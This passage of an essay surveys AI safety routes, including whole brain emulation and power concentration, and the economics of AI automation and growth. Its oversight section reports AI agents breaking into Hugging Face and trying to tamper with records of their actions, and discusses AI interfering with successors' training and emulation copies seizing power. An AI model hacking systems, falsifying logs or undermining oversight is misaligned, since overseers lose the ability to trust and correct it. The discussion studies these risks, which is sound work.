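A single company would find all this much harder. Davidson imagines one that owns $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before rivals match its AI. To overtake the $400 trillion in the rest of the world, its capital would have to double every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion. If its capital doubled once a year, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion when those nine months ended. Davidson later came to see monthly doubling as more plausible, because a software explosion might come first and produce AI well beyond human level.

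A route through factories would therefore give more countries influence at the start and more time to use it, but they might not keep it. The leader might make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming most of the solar system's energy and materials. Power could also be spread widely among countries but highly concentrated within each one. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in rapid industrial growth, and whether they could win the industrial race after losing the race to AGI.

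Concentration within countries would be a slow version of another of the three risks that Chan and colleagues describe, the erosion of checks on power. They also mention that the spread of technology could help preserve those checks, and that advances in fields where defence has the advantage might even make relations between states more stable.

### Whether people could understand and direct the result

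The remaining risk on their list is loss of oversight. As AI takes over research, people get fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. A system with unintended goals could interfere with the training of its successors, so the fault might remain after the system is replaced. Chan and colleagues say that recent AI systems have become harder to oversee, and that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also tried to tamper with records of their actions.

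AI could speed up safety research, but how much this helps depends on whether people can check the results. It is easy to confirm that a program runs faster, but much harder to confirm that a system would behave well when nobody was watching. Automated research may therefore improve capabilities sooner than it improves control, even if a company works equally hard on both.

Bostrom judged routes partly by how much their builders would have to understand. He preferred AI worked out from mathematical first principles, and compared borrowing ideas from the brain to copying a classmate's exam answers. He disliked both that approach and reliance on brute computing power because either could succeed without anyone fully understanding what they had built.

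Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compared emulation with two other kinds of human-level AI. Programmers build designed AI from the ground up. Brain-inspired (neuromorphic) AI borrows features of the brain's architecture without copying any particular brain. Eth drew a J-shaped curve of expected safety against similarity to the human brain. On this curve, safety falls from designed to brain-inspired AI, because the system gets messier and harder to align with chosen values. It rises again close to a full copy of a brain, which would inherit compassion and other human motives, and emulation ends up safer than designed AI. The curve illustrates Eth's argument and is not based on measurements.

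Today's learned AI is hard to place on this curve. Eth counts extensions of machine learning as designed AI, but nobody chose a language model's billions of parameters one by one, so it has much of the messiness that was supposed to distinguish brain-inspired AI. It is closer to the brute-force approach Bostrom disliked than to the mathematical one he preferred. Language models learn a great deal about human values from text, but a system can contain information about what people want without having the goal of providing it. The designed end of Eth's curve should probably be lower for this kind of AI, which makes emulation look better by comparison and brain-inspired AI less exceptional.

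Eth expects people to find emulations easier to assess, because psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies. Brains also tolerate small errors, whereas a small mistake in a designed system might have large effects. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom replies that people would have much less idea how a modified emulation would behave. An emulation that became superintelligent through editing would lose some of the familiarity that made it attractive.

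### Whose values, and whose interests

An emulation would start with the values of the person scanned, so the outcome depends heavily on who that is. Eth expects early candidates to be more ethical than average, since most people would rather upload someone better than themselves than someone worse, but concedes that market pressure might matter more. In Hanson's economy of copied workers, employers choose the most profitable minds. Those minds might be patient, careful and law-abiding, but fierce competition could still lead companies to neglect safeguards. Bostrom doubted that human nature was a good model to copy.

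Eth argues that an emulation would be unlikely to take over soon after it arrived, because billions of people already have human-level intelligence and none has managed it. Unlike those people, however, an emulation could make a million copies of itself. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon warned that a "clan" of copies of one person might take over by economic means or by hacking. Such copies might trust one another far more than ordinary conspirators do. The table therefore lists the concentration of power under emulation as potentially very high, despite the competition in Hanson's account.

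Emulations also have the strongest claim to moral standing of any software on the list. A passage from Calum Chace's book *Surviving AI*, reproduced in *brain emulation*, gives the usual argument that if a brain produces a mind, an accurate enough model of the brain does too. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on living tissue would disagree.

This claim conflicts with some of the safety benefits. Salamon described saving a copy of a worker at peak productivity and restarting it whenever its mood changed. A project could also test the same person repeatedly, then place copies in tightly controlled roles. She acknowledged that moral objections might prevent these practices, and a project that respected those objections would have fewer ways to make its emulations safe.

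Learned AI raises the same issue, but with much less evidence to judge it by. A model trained on human descriptions of feelings can produce similar descriptions whether or not it feels anything. Treating conscious systems as tools could cause suffering on an enormous scale, while giving rights to systems that feel nothing might make dangerous software harder to switch off. Enhancing people avoids both problems, which is an advantage of that route, although it is very slow.

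### Whether emulation should come first

Many early writers on AI safety hoped that whole brain emulation would arrive before other human-level AI. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reported an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, in which the vast majority of respondents thought emulation would allow a safer start to AGI. The poll is weak evidence, since people who attend such workshops are not typical.

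One reason is that emulating human researchers could give a project more time to think. In Salamon's example, a project is four years ahead of its nearest rival, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If its emulated researchers ran a thousand times as fast as people, they would have 4,000 years of thinking time in which to design safeguards. Computers would seem a thousand times slower to them, which Salamon counted as an advantage because experimental AI programs would be easier to keep track of. But the researchers would have only four years' worth of computing for their experiments, so the extra time would help most with problems that people can solve by thinking.

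Emulations might also help teach AI what people value. Eth notes that some methods depend on human feedback, and fast emulations could provide far more of it than biological people can.

Bostrom's main objection was that emulation would be followed by a second transition, to AI, because AI is ultimately more powerful, and that this transition would have its own dangers. He thought it should be less explosive than the first, because emulations would already be numerous and fast, and that emulations would probably find it easier to control an AI whose abilities were closer to their own. He concluded that emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk was unclear.

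Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that the transition to emulation carries a 5% risk. Developing emulation first would then be safer only if it lowered the risk of the later transition to AI below about 16%. If it lowered that risk to 10%, the total risk would be 14.5% instead of 20%.

Bostrom's other objection was that partial success at copying brains might produce brain-inspired AI instead of emulations. In the example, if brain-inspired AI carried a 40% risk, the effort would do more harm than good once the chance of producing it instead of emulations passed about 22%. But if today's learned AI is about as hard to understand as brain-inspired AI would be, the two may be similarly risky. Brain-inspired AI would then also carry a 20% risk in the example, and the effort would not backfire unless it made AI arrive sooner. The objection was stronger when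 the alternative seemed likely to be a carefully designed system.

*Superintelligence 27* lists the circumstances in which Bostrom thought promoting emulation made more sense. They include pessimism about people's ability to control AI, less concern about a second transition, and an expectation that emulation and AI would arrive at about the same time. Many people now share the pessimism, but it no longer looks realistic to expect emulation and AI to arrive so close together.

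### Whether anyone can choose the order

Suppose that at present rates AGI would take ten years and emulation thirty. Emulation would arrive first only if research on it became more than three times as fast without speeding up AI at all. Salamon was already most uncertain about this part of the plan. Emulation needs computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in any of them can also help brain-like AI.

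Eth recommended speeding up protective technologies instead of trying to slow down dangerous ones. Fewer people work on the protective ones, so each additional person can make more difference, while trying to slow down dangerous ones meets powerful opposition and may leave the work to less cautious developers. He favored developing nanoscale probes that could record activity inside a living brain, because he thought emulation would probably need them and brain-inspired AI might not. Researchers are still pursuing the wider idea, and Foresight Institute's *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) included a talk on brain mapping and AI safety. However, the field is small enough that even if it doubled in size, its results could still come much too late.

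Emulation might still arrive between AGI and superintelligence. Salamon raised the possibility that a partly controlled AI could help build emulations, which would then help build more advanced AI. Chan and colleagues mention the speculative idea that AI could speed up work on brain-computer interfaces, which would let people think and coordinate much faster. Both plans would need developers to hold AI at an intermediate level for years while slower laboratory work caught up, so they depend on the same restraint as pacing AI directly.

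Bostrom thought the most attractive path might be to enhance human intelligence first, so that more capable people would oversee the arrival of machine intelligence, even if it came somewhat sooner as a result. Children selected as embryos today would almost certainly grow up too late to oversee it.

Governments and companies can still influence the order of developments within learned AI. Chan and colleagues suggest using tax incentives, prizes, shares of computing power and advance promises to buy useful products to encourage safety research and beneficial uses of AI. They also want early safeguards on power, such as requirements that AI systems follow the law and tools that help citizens detect when governments use AI unlawfully. These measures would help under any type of explosion, but would matter most in a software explosion, which would leave the least time to introduce them.

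Public policy might influence which type of explosion happens. If governments limited automated software research while chip production continued, progress would depend more on factories and suppliers, and more countries would have a say in it. But chips would accumulate while the limits held, creating what Bostrom called a hardware overhang, a large stock of computing power ready for use when better software arrives. If one company then broke the limits or a government lifted them, the software explosion could be larger and more sudden than the one the limits had prevented.

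## Automation task by task, and what has been measured

Companies already use learned AI for ordinary work. Economists usually analyse the effects with a task-based model, which treats production as many tasks, each done by people or by machines. For example, a bookkeeper enters figures, looks for mistakes and explains the accounts to a client, and software might take over only the first task.

In this model, automation affects workers in three ways. It displaces them from the tasks that machines take over. It also raises productivity, which makes goods cheaper and increases demand for the tasks people still do. Finally, it may create new tasks for people, such as supervising the machines or making products that didn't exist before.

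### Why wages can rise or fall

In the simplest version of the model, each task receives a fixed share of total spending, and the average wage is labour's share of output multiplied by output per worker. Suppose people do 60% of the work by value, and machines take over tasks worth 6% of the total. Labour's share drops to 54%, so output per worker has to rise by 11% to keep the average wage unchanged.

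Whether it rises that much depends on how much better the machines are. If they halve the cost of those tasks and the stock of machines stays the same, output rises by 3 or 4% and wages fall by about 7%. If they cut the cost by 90%, output rises by about 14% and wages rise by about 3%. Machines that are only slightly cheaper than workers therefore hurt wages most, because they displace just as many people but add much less to output.

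The result also changes over time, because high profits encourage investors to build more machines, and extra machines make the remaining human work more valuable. In the first case, wages would end up about 8% higher instead of 7% lower if investment kept the price of machines from rising. This reversal takes years of investment and requires plenty of tasks that only people can do.

Averages also hide differences between occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of American payrolls, cites work by David Autor and Neil Thompson on how the effects of automation depend on which tasks machines take over. If machines do the parts of a job that need little expertise, employers may hire fewer people but pay them more, since the remaining work is harder. If machines do the expert parts, more people can do what is left, and pay may fall.

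### Acemoglu's estimate of 2024

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu used the task-based model to estimate how much AI would add to American productivity over ten years. The published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), relies on a form of Hulten's theorem, in which the gain for the whole economy equals the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

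Acemoglu based the share of tasks on research that rated about 20% of them as exposed to AI. A study of computer vision suggested that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those exposed tasks within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He based the saving on experiments in writing and customer support, in which AI cut labour costs by about 27% on average. Labour makes up a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a rise of 0.66% in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

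That is about 0.07% a year. Investment adds a little more, and MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports his estimate that total output will rise by 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade. For comparison, American productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947.

The multiplication is sound, but it depends on three assumptions that events have since tested. One is that AI's capabilities would stay roughly as they were in the early experiments. They have improved, most visibly in programming, where newer tools have raised output several times as much as the first ones did. Costs matter too, because the 23% figure depends on what firms find profitable. If computing costs fall fourfold each year, a rate Genewein and colleagues consider conservative, an AI system that costs four times a worker's wage today would match the wage in a year and cost a quarter of it in two, unless the work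 came to need a larger model.

The estimate also leaves out new products and new tasks for people. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* discusses these as possible benefits, but Acemoglu asked where the new tasks would come from and answered, "I don't think we know those yet". Executives now credit new products and higher demand with much of their productivity gain from AI. This is weak evidence against leaving new products out, because a product that wins customers from a rival adds much less to the economy than to the company selling it.

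Finally, Acemoglu assumed that AI would not speed up research. AI now does some of the work of AI research, and Genewein and colleagues list results in other fields, including a proposed proof of a conjecture about quantum computing and a system in which AI agents compete to suggest new uses for existing drugs. A new use for a drug adds nothing to productivity until doctors can prescribe it, so the assumption may be wrong but have caused little error so far.

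The table shows how the estimate changes with different inputs. Only the first row is Acemoglu's.

| Case | Share of tasks | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| All exposed tasks become profitable to automate | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| The saving also doubles | 20% | 28.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| Twice as many tasks, and costs fall by half | 40% | 50% | 20% | 1.8% |

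The inputs in the last row would nearly double productivity growth under the same theorem that gave Acemoglu his small estimate. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines why he predicts so much less growth than many other economists, and these two inputs explain much of the difference. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also changes the timing, combining Acemoglu's framework with an adoption timeline based on earlier technologies. It notes that new data could change its results significantly.

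So 0.66% is best treated as an estimate of how much the AI of 2023 would have raised productivity if it had never improved. The true figure won't be known until the decade ends, and it could still be small, because better tools raise productivity only where firms use them and the rest of the work can keep up.

### What firms report

The broadest evidence from firms comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The survey sampled firms of different kinds in set proportions, so the answers don't come only from AI enthusiasts. Around 70% of the firms use AI. Over two thirds of the executives regularly use it themselves, but average use is only an hour and a half a week.

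According to ITPro, 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity. Yotzov and colleagues report that the same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to reduce employment by 0.7%. Employees, by contrast, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

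If the executives are right, the gain over three years will be about twice what Acemoglu expected over ten. However, they were probably thinking of output per worker, which also rises when firms buy more equipment. Executives' forecasts for their own companies can also easily be too hopeful, and those who report no effect may have missed a small one. If AI saves a tenth of the staff an hour in a 40-hour week, the firm gains 0.25%, far less than its sales vary from year to year.

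Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of 734 executives. Adoption was widespread but shallow, mostly consisting of paid subscriptions. The executives expected a small overall fall in employment, with larger companies cutting routine clerical jobs and smaller ones adding technical jobs. Baslandze and colleagues also describe a productivity paradox like those seen with earlier technologies, which they think probably reflects a delay before the benefits reach revenue. Unlike with those technologies, the typical firm has invested little in new capital.

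The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey gives a much lower adoption rate, with about one firm in five using AI in 2026. Much of the difference could come from whom each survey counts. The Census figure gives a restaurant with five employees the same weight as a large bank, and most firms are small. For example, if a tenth of 80 firms with five workers each and half of 20 firms with 100 workers each use AI, only 18% of all the firms use it, but they employ 43% of the workers. Neither number measures how much work the AI does.

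### Young workers in exposed occupations

Surveys of firms can miss changes that affect only some workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for such changes in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their August 2026 update covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026, all at the same set of firms. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could in principle help with.

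The sample showed no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, it grew by about 4%.

Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

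This gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people. Departures don't explain it, since they fell at least as much in exposed jobs as elsewhere. Base pay hardly changed, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. A one standard deviation increase in handing tasks over was associated with about 10% lower employment growth for the youngest workers, and the difference shrank steadily with age. Working with AI was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40. The task-based model would predict this if AI replaced knowledge that people learn from books and helped those who had learned from experience.

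Critics have proposed other causes. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Others point to remote work, which may make it harder to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by adjusting for each explanation and then comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| Adjustment | Employment growth of 22–25-year-olds, most exposed minus least exposed |
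|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap by this test, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020, so it may not capture how the later increases affected office work. The gap also remains when the technology industry is excluded. The role of remote work is less settled, because Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that it accounts for much of the pattern in a different dataset, built from online professional profiles and job advertisements.

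Education is the biggest difficulty. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the estimate is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The pandemic disrupted schooling, so employers may have become warier of recent graduates. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people in the most exposed jobs still did worse than those in the least exposed, which is hard to attribute to weaker graduates.

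Exposed occupations had also been losing ground before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed occupations, they gained about 13 points early in the pandemic, lost that gain by late 2022, and have since fallen about 17 points further.

The gap may be smaller across the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources agree closely about professional, information and financial services. A reasonable reading is that young people are finding it harder to enter exposed office jobs, that AI is probably one of the causes, and that nobody can yet say how much of the 19% is due to it.

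### More code, but few extra products

AI has changed software development more than any other work, and researchers can measure its effects at each stage from writing code to releasing a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding agents that work interactively with the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

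The gains shrank at each later stage. MIT Sloan reports that developers with AI tools started 50% more projects but made only 30% more releases. App stores received moderately more new apps, but people didn't use apps more in total.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose that finished software depends equally on writing code and on human work such as deciding what to build. Then 180% more code with no more human work would raise output by about 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The model fits the 30% rise in releases fairly well, and it implies that further improvements in coding tools would add very little unless they also sped up the human steps.

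*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a medium-sized software company where one of those human steps, code review, could not keep up. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output within a year with the help of AI. The company measured output by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally check before accepting. The study covers 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

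The company reached its target in the tenth month, when developers averaged 44 pull requests each, up from 21 before the announcement. To separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to other developers at the company in the same month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and continued to rise with use, reaching 1.46 times its earlier level. Developers chose when to start, so part of the gain could reflect differences in how keen they were. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give gains of 14 to 18%, neither clearly different from zero.

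The typical pull request nearly doubled in size, so the extra work wasn't just old work cut into smaller pieces. But the number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated review grew to cover 84% by the end. Developers didn't have to undo changes more often, which is somewhat reassuring, but some software faults take years to appear.

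Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. The higher figure works out to roughly $19 per pull request, which is still cheap compared with an engineer's salary. AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. Most organisations should expect smaller gains, because this company had newer code than many banks or governments and put no limit on AI spending.

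The share of code written by AI can be a misleading guide to how much AI raises output. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), an earlier study of 160,000 developers, estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this raised developers' output by 3.6%, mainly benefiting experienced developers.

### Customer service and health care

The same technology can have different effects elsewhere, depending on how easily people can check the work, what the law requires, how much of the job is physical, and whether lower costs bring in more customers. The entries below are mostly judgements, except for the last row.

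| | Software | Customer service | Health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the work | Tests find many errors within minutes | Customers soon know whether the answer helped | Some mistakes take years to appear |
| Regulation and liability | Light for most products | Moderate | Heavy |
| Physical work | Almost none | Little | A large part |
| Extra demand if costs fall | Potentially large | Small for complaints and routine questions | Large where patients are waiting |
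| Measured so far | Much more code, somewhat more releases | Fewer young workers, steady numbers of older ones | Sources disagree |

Customer service is easy to automate in several respects, since companies have years of recorded conversations to train AI on, and a system that fails can pass the caller to a person. Early studies found that AI helped the least experienced agents most, but an employer whose beginners work faster may need fewer of them. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, reports that employment has fallen among the youngest customer service workers, while it has stayed fairly stable or grown among older ones.

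Demand helps explain why higher productivity can cost jobs in one occupation and create them in another. Suppose AI halves the labour needed for each unit of a service, and the price also halves. If demand responds weakly, with an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 41% more and total working hours fall by 29%. With an elasticity of 2, they buy four times as much and hours double. Customer service is probably closer to the first case, since people don't complain much more when complaints become cheaper to handle. Software could be closer to the second, but app use has been flat, which suggests that people's time limits how much more software they want.

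Much of the work in health care is still beyond what software can do. If a nurse spends a quarter of a shift on records and AI halves that time, it frees an eighth of the shift, enough to care for at most about 14% more patients. A hospital with a waiting list would probably use the time for patients instead of cutting staff. Rules on staffing and professional licences would also slow any cuts. Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction for research, where AI might become able to do the work but people still do it because of regulation or slow adoption.

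The employment data on health care conflict. For education, health and public administration together, the payroll records show young people in the most exposed jobs doing 7 points worse than those in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, while the government survey shows them doing 25 points better. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its answers accounts for about 13 of those 25 points, but the survey would still show them doing better without it. Applying the payroll figures for office work to hospitals could therefore get even the direction wrong.

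### What the figures leave out

Most of these studies observe existing firms doing existing tasks, so they are likely to miss new kinds of work. The payroll study includes few firms with fewer than ten employees and follows only firms that stayed in the sample throughout, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave. Applications to start new businesses in the United States are well above their pre-pandemic level. If some of the missing entry-level jobs have moved to small new companies, the payroll data would include the losses but not the gains. But startups built around AI seem to hire fewer and more senior people, so they may not replace many of those jobs.

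The firms in the payroll records are also anonymous, so researchers can't compare those that use AI heavily with those that don't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared states instead. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least in the states where people use it least. This is consistent with AI causing the decline, but the states with the heaviest AI use may also have more technology companies and more remote work.

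A better test would be to give AI tools to randomly chosen teams or offices and track their hiring, pay and finished output for several years. Randomized trials so far have mostly timed people on single tasks, which can't show whether a company ends up with more customers or fewer employees. But the tools change quickly, so by the time a trial lasting several years had measured one generation's effect on hiring, firms would be using another.

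Some problems may take even longer to appear. Experienced workers have kept their jobs partly because they have knowledge that AI lacks, much of which they gained as beginners. A firm that stops hiring beginners saves money at once, but it may have too few experienced people in ten years. Whether that matters depends on how much of their work AI can do by then.

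## From automated sectors to accelerating growth

Acemoglu's method multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each, which works well when the savings are small. When they are large, the gain depends more and more on the tasks AI doesn't affect. A bakery with a free, instant oven still needs somebody to buy flour and serve customers. The same growth theory can therefore predict a gain of 2% or growth that keeps speeding up, depending on how much of the economy machines can run and how easily people can do without the rest.

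### What an infinitely productive sector is worth

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats the economy as a large set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution, σ, below 1, so every task is essential. The paper calls the tasks "weak links" because the scarcest one limits total output.

The arithmetic is simplest when σ is 0.5. If a share s of the economy becomes m times as productive and the rest stays as it was, output is multiplied by

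1 / (1 − s + s/m)

As m rises without limit, s/m approaches zero and the output multiple approaches 1/(1 − s). In an example from a talk by Jones and Tonetti, reported in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer. For other values of σ below 1, the limit is (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

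| Share made infinitely productive | Output if σ = 0.25 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% higher | 2% higher | 8% higher |
| 30% | 13% higher | 43% higher | 4.2 times |
| 90% | 2.2 times | 10 times | 10,000 times |
| 99% | 4.6 times | 100 times | 100 million times |

σ hardly matters for a small sector, but it matters enormously for an almost fully automated economy, where the evidence is thinnest. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, which is related to σ but distinct from it. Demirer and colleagues' figure for programming was 0.25. Both estimates come from work in which people still do a large part, so neither is a safe guide to an economy where people do only a tenth of the work.

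The calculation also assumes that every worker stays in the same job. If the people and equipment from the automated part moved to the remaining tasks, and were equally useful there, the multiple with σ at 0.5 would be 1/(1 − s)². Unlimited software would then raise output by 4%, automating 30% of the economy would double it, and automating 90% would raise it a hundredfold. Retraining takes years, so the earlier, smaller figures are a better guide to the short run.

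Most of the gain from improving any one sector comes early. If 30% of the economy becomes ten times as productive, output rises by 37%, and further improvement in that sector can add only another six percentage points. The sector's share of spending falls from 30% to about 4% because its products are so much cheaper. Spending therefore shifts towards whatever is hardest to improve, an effect related to what economists call Baumol's cost disease. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers, which now have 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, while people's productivity has grown by far less.

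Now suppose that machines take over another 2% of the original economy each year, and that each automated task immediately becomes free. Output grows by 2% in the first year. After 25 years, half the original economy is automated, but output has only doubled, an average of 2.8% a year, and it is growing at about 4%. Annual growth reaches 25% after 45 years and 100% after 48. Growth speeds up even though the pace of automation is constant, because each year's 2% is a larger fraction of what remains. The effects on individual sectors can therefore look modest until very little is left to automate.

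Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward, since damage to one link can cause large losses. With σ at 0.5, making software infinitely productive adds 2% to output, while cutting its productivity to a hundredth of the present level would reduce output by two thirds. An AI system that was superhuman only at software engineering could enable someone to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

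### Weak links in the past and the future

Jones and Tonetti used the same theory to work out what automation has already contributed. A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so it gains nothing at first and benefits only later, as the machine improves. They estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. At that rate, a machine that matches a worker today would be 34% more productive than the worker after ten years and more than four times as productive after fifty.

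Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had. They estimate that total factor productivity would have grown only 13% as much by 2023 as it actually did. Most of the growth came from giving machines more tasks, because improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon adds little when the other tasks, the weak links, limit output. But they identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic", and they describe their numbers as preliminary.

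In the simulations of the future, automation produces ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy advance like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060. Growth accelerates in both cases, but it becomes explosive only when the last weak links disappear.

The results are sensitive to the calibration. In Jones and Tonetti's slides from January 2026, which used an older calibration, output was just 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060. That is about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year until 2040. Output also followed much the same path for 75 years whether or not growth eventually exploded, so people could learn very little from decades of ordinary growth figures about which future they were in.

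*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. Economists consider them a serious constraint, while AI researchers expect large effects within decades or even years. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on Jones's essay, but accepts that AI's capabilities will keep growing very quickly. Jones himself considers it "distinctly possible" that growth, which has been about 2% a year for 150 years, will accelerate.

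On the other side, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes. Output doubles every 5.7 years at 13% and every 2.6 years at 30%. Either rate would be far outside the experience of any rich country.

### What has to be automated for growth to accelerate

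Hanson's economy of copied workers grows quickly because investors can manufacture workers as well as equipment. Machines that could do every task, including making more machines, would have the same effect.

In the simplest model of such an economy, output is A × K, where K is the stock of machines and A is each machine's yearly output. If machines don't wear out and owners reinvest a fraction v of output, the stock grows at the rate vA.

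| What machines do | What happens to A | What happens to growth |
|---|---|---|
| All production, while technology stands still | Constant | Permanently higher, but steady |
| All production, while people improve technology at a steady rate | Rises exponentially | Keeps rising, but is finite at every date |
| All production and all research | Rises faster as machines multiply | Reaches infinity in finite time |

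Suppose machines produce 40% of their own value each year, owners reinvest half of that, and 5% of the machines wear out. The economy then grows by 15% a year and doubles about every five years, without any new inventions. If people also doubled the machines' productivity (A) every twenty years, growth would rise to 35% a year after twenty years and 75% after forty.

Automating research changes the result again. If machines are the workforce in Jones's research equation, then dA/dt = δK^λA^(1−β), and over time A rises roughly in proportion to K^(λ/(1+β)). If λ and β are both 1, A doubles whenever the number of machines quadruples. The growth rate also doubles, so each quadrupling takes half as long as the last, and infinitely many occur in a finite time.

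Growth can accelerate this way even when r, the returns to research effort, is well below 1. If β were 3, r would be a third, and a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips would die out. But in a fully automated economy, A would still double with each 16-fold increase in machines, and growth would still accelerate, because the supply of researchers would grow fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. In practice, land, energy or something else would become scarce long before output reached infinity.

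Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out much of this theory in 2017. As Jones and Tonetti summarise it, explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but otherwise bottlenecks may prevent it. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), however, the 2017 paper concludes that the sectors hardest to improve would limit growth.

Trammell and Korinek's review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, gives more weight to production. They find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth across a wide range of models, whereas automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) lists the outcomes they examine: the three in the table and a fall in the growth rate, possibly to below zero.

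Workers might not share in the gains. Total wages are output multiplied by labour's share of it, and in these models output grows explosively while labour's share falls sharply. If output rose tenfold and labour's share fell from 60% to 5%, total wages would drop by about a sixth. Trammell and Korinek say wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how much production relies on natural resources. While weak-link tasks remain, the people who do them are scarce and can earn a great deal. Pay could therefore rise for decades and then fall as machines took over the last tasks.

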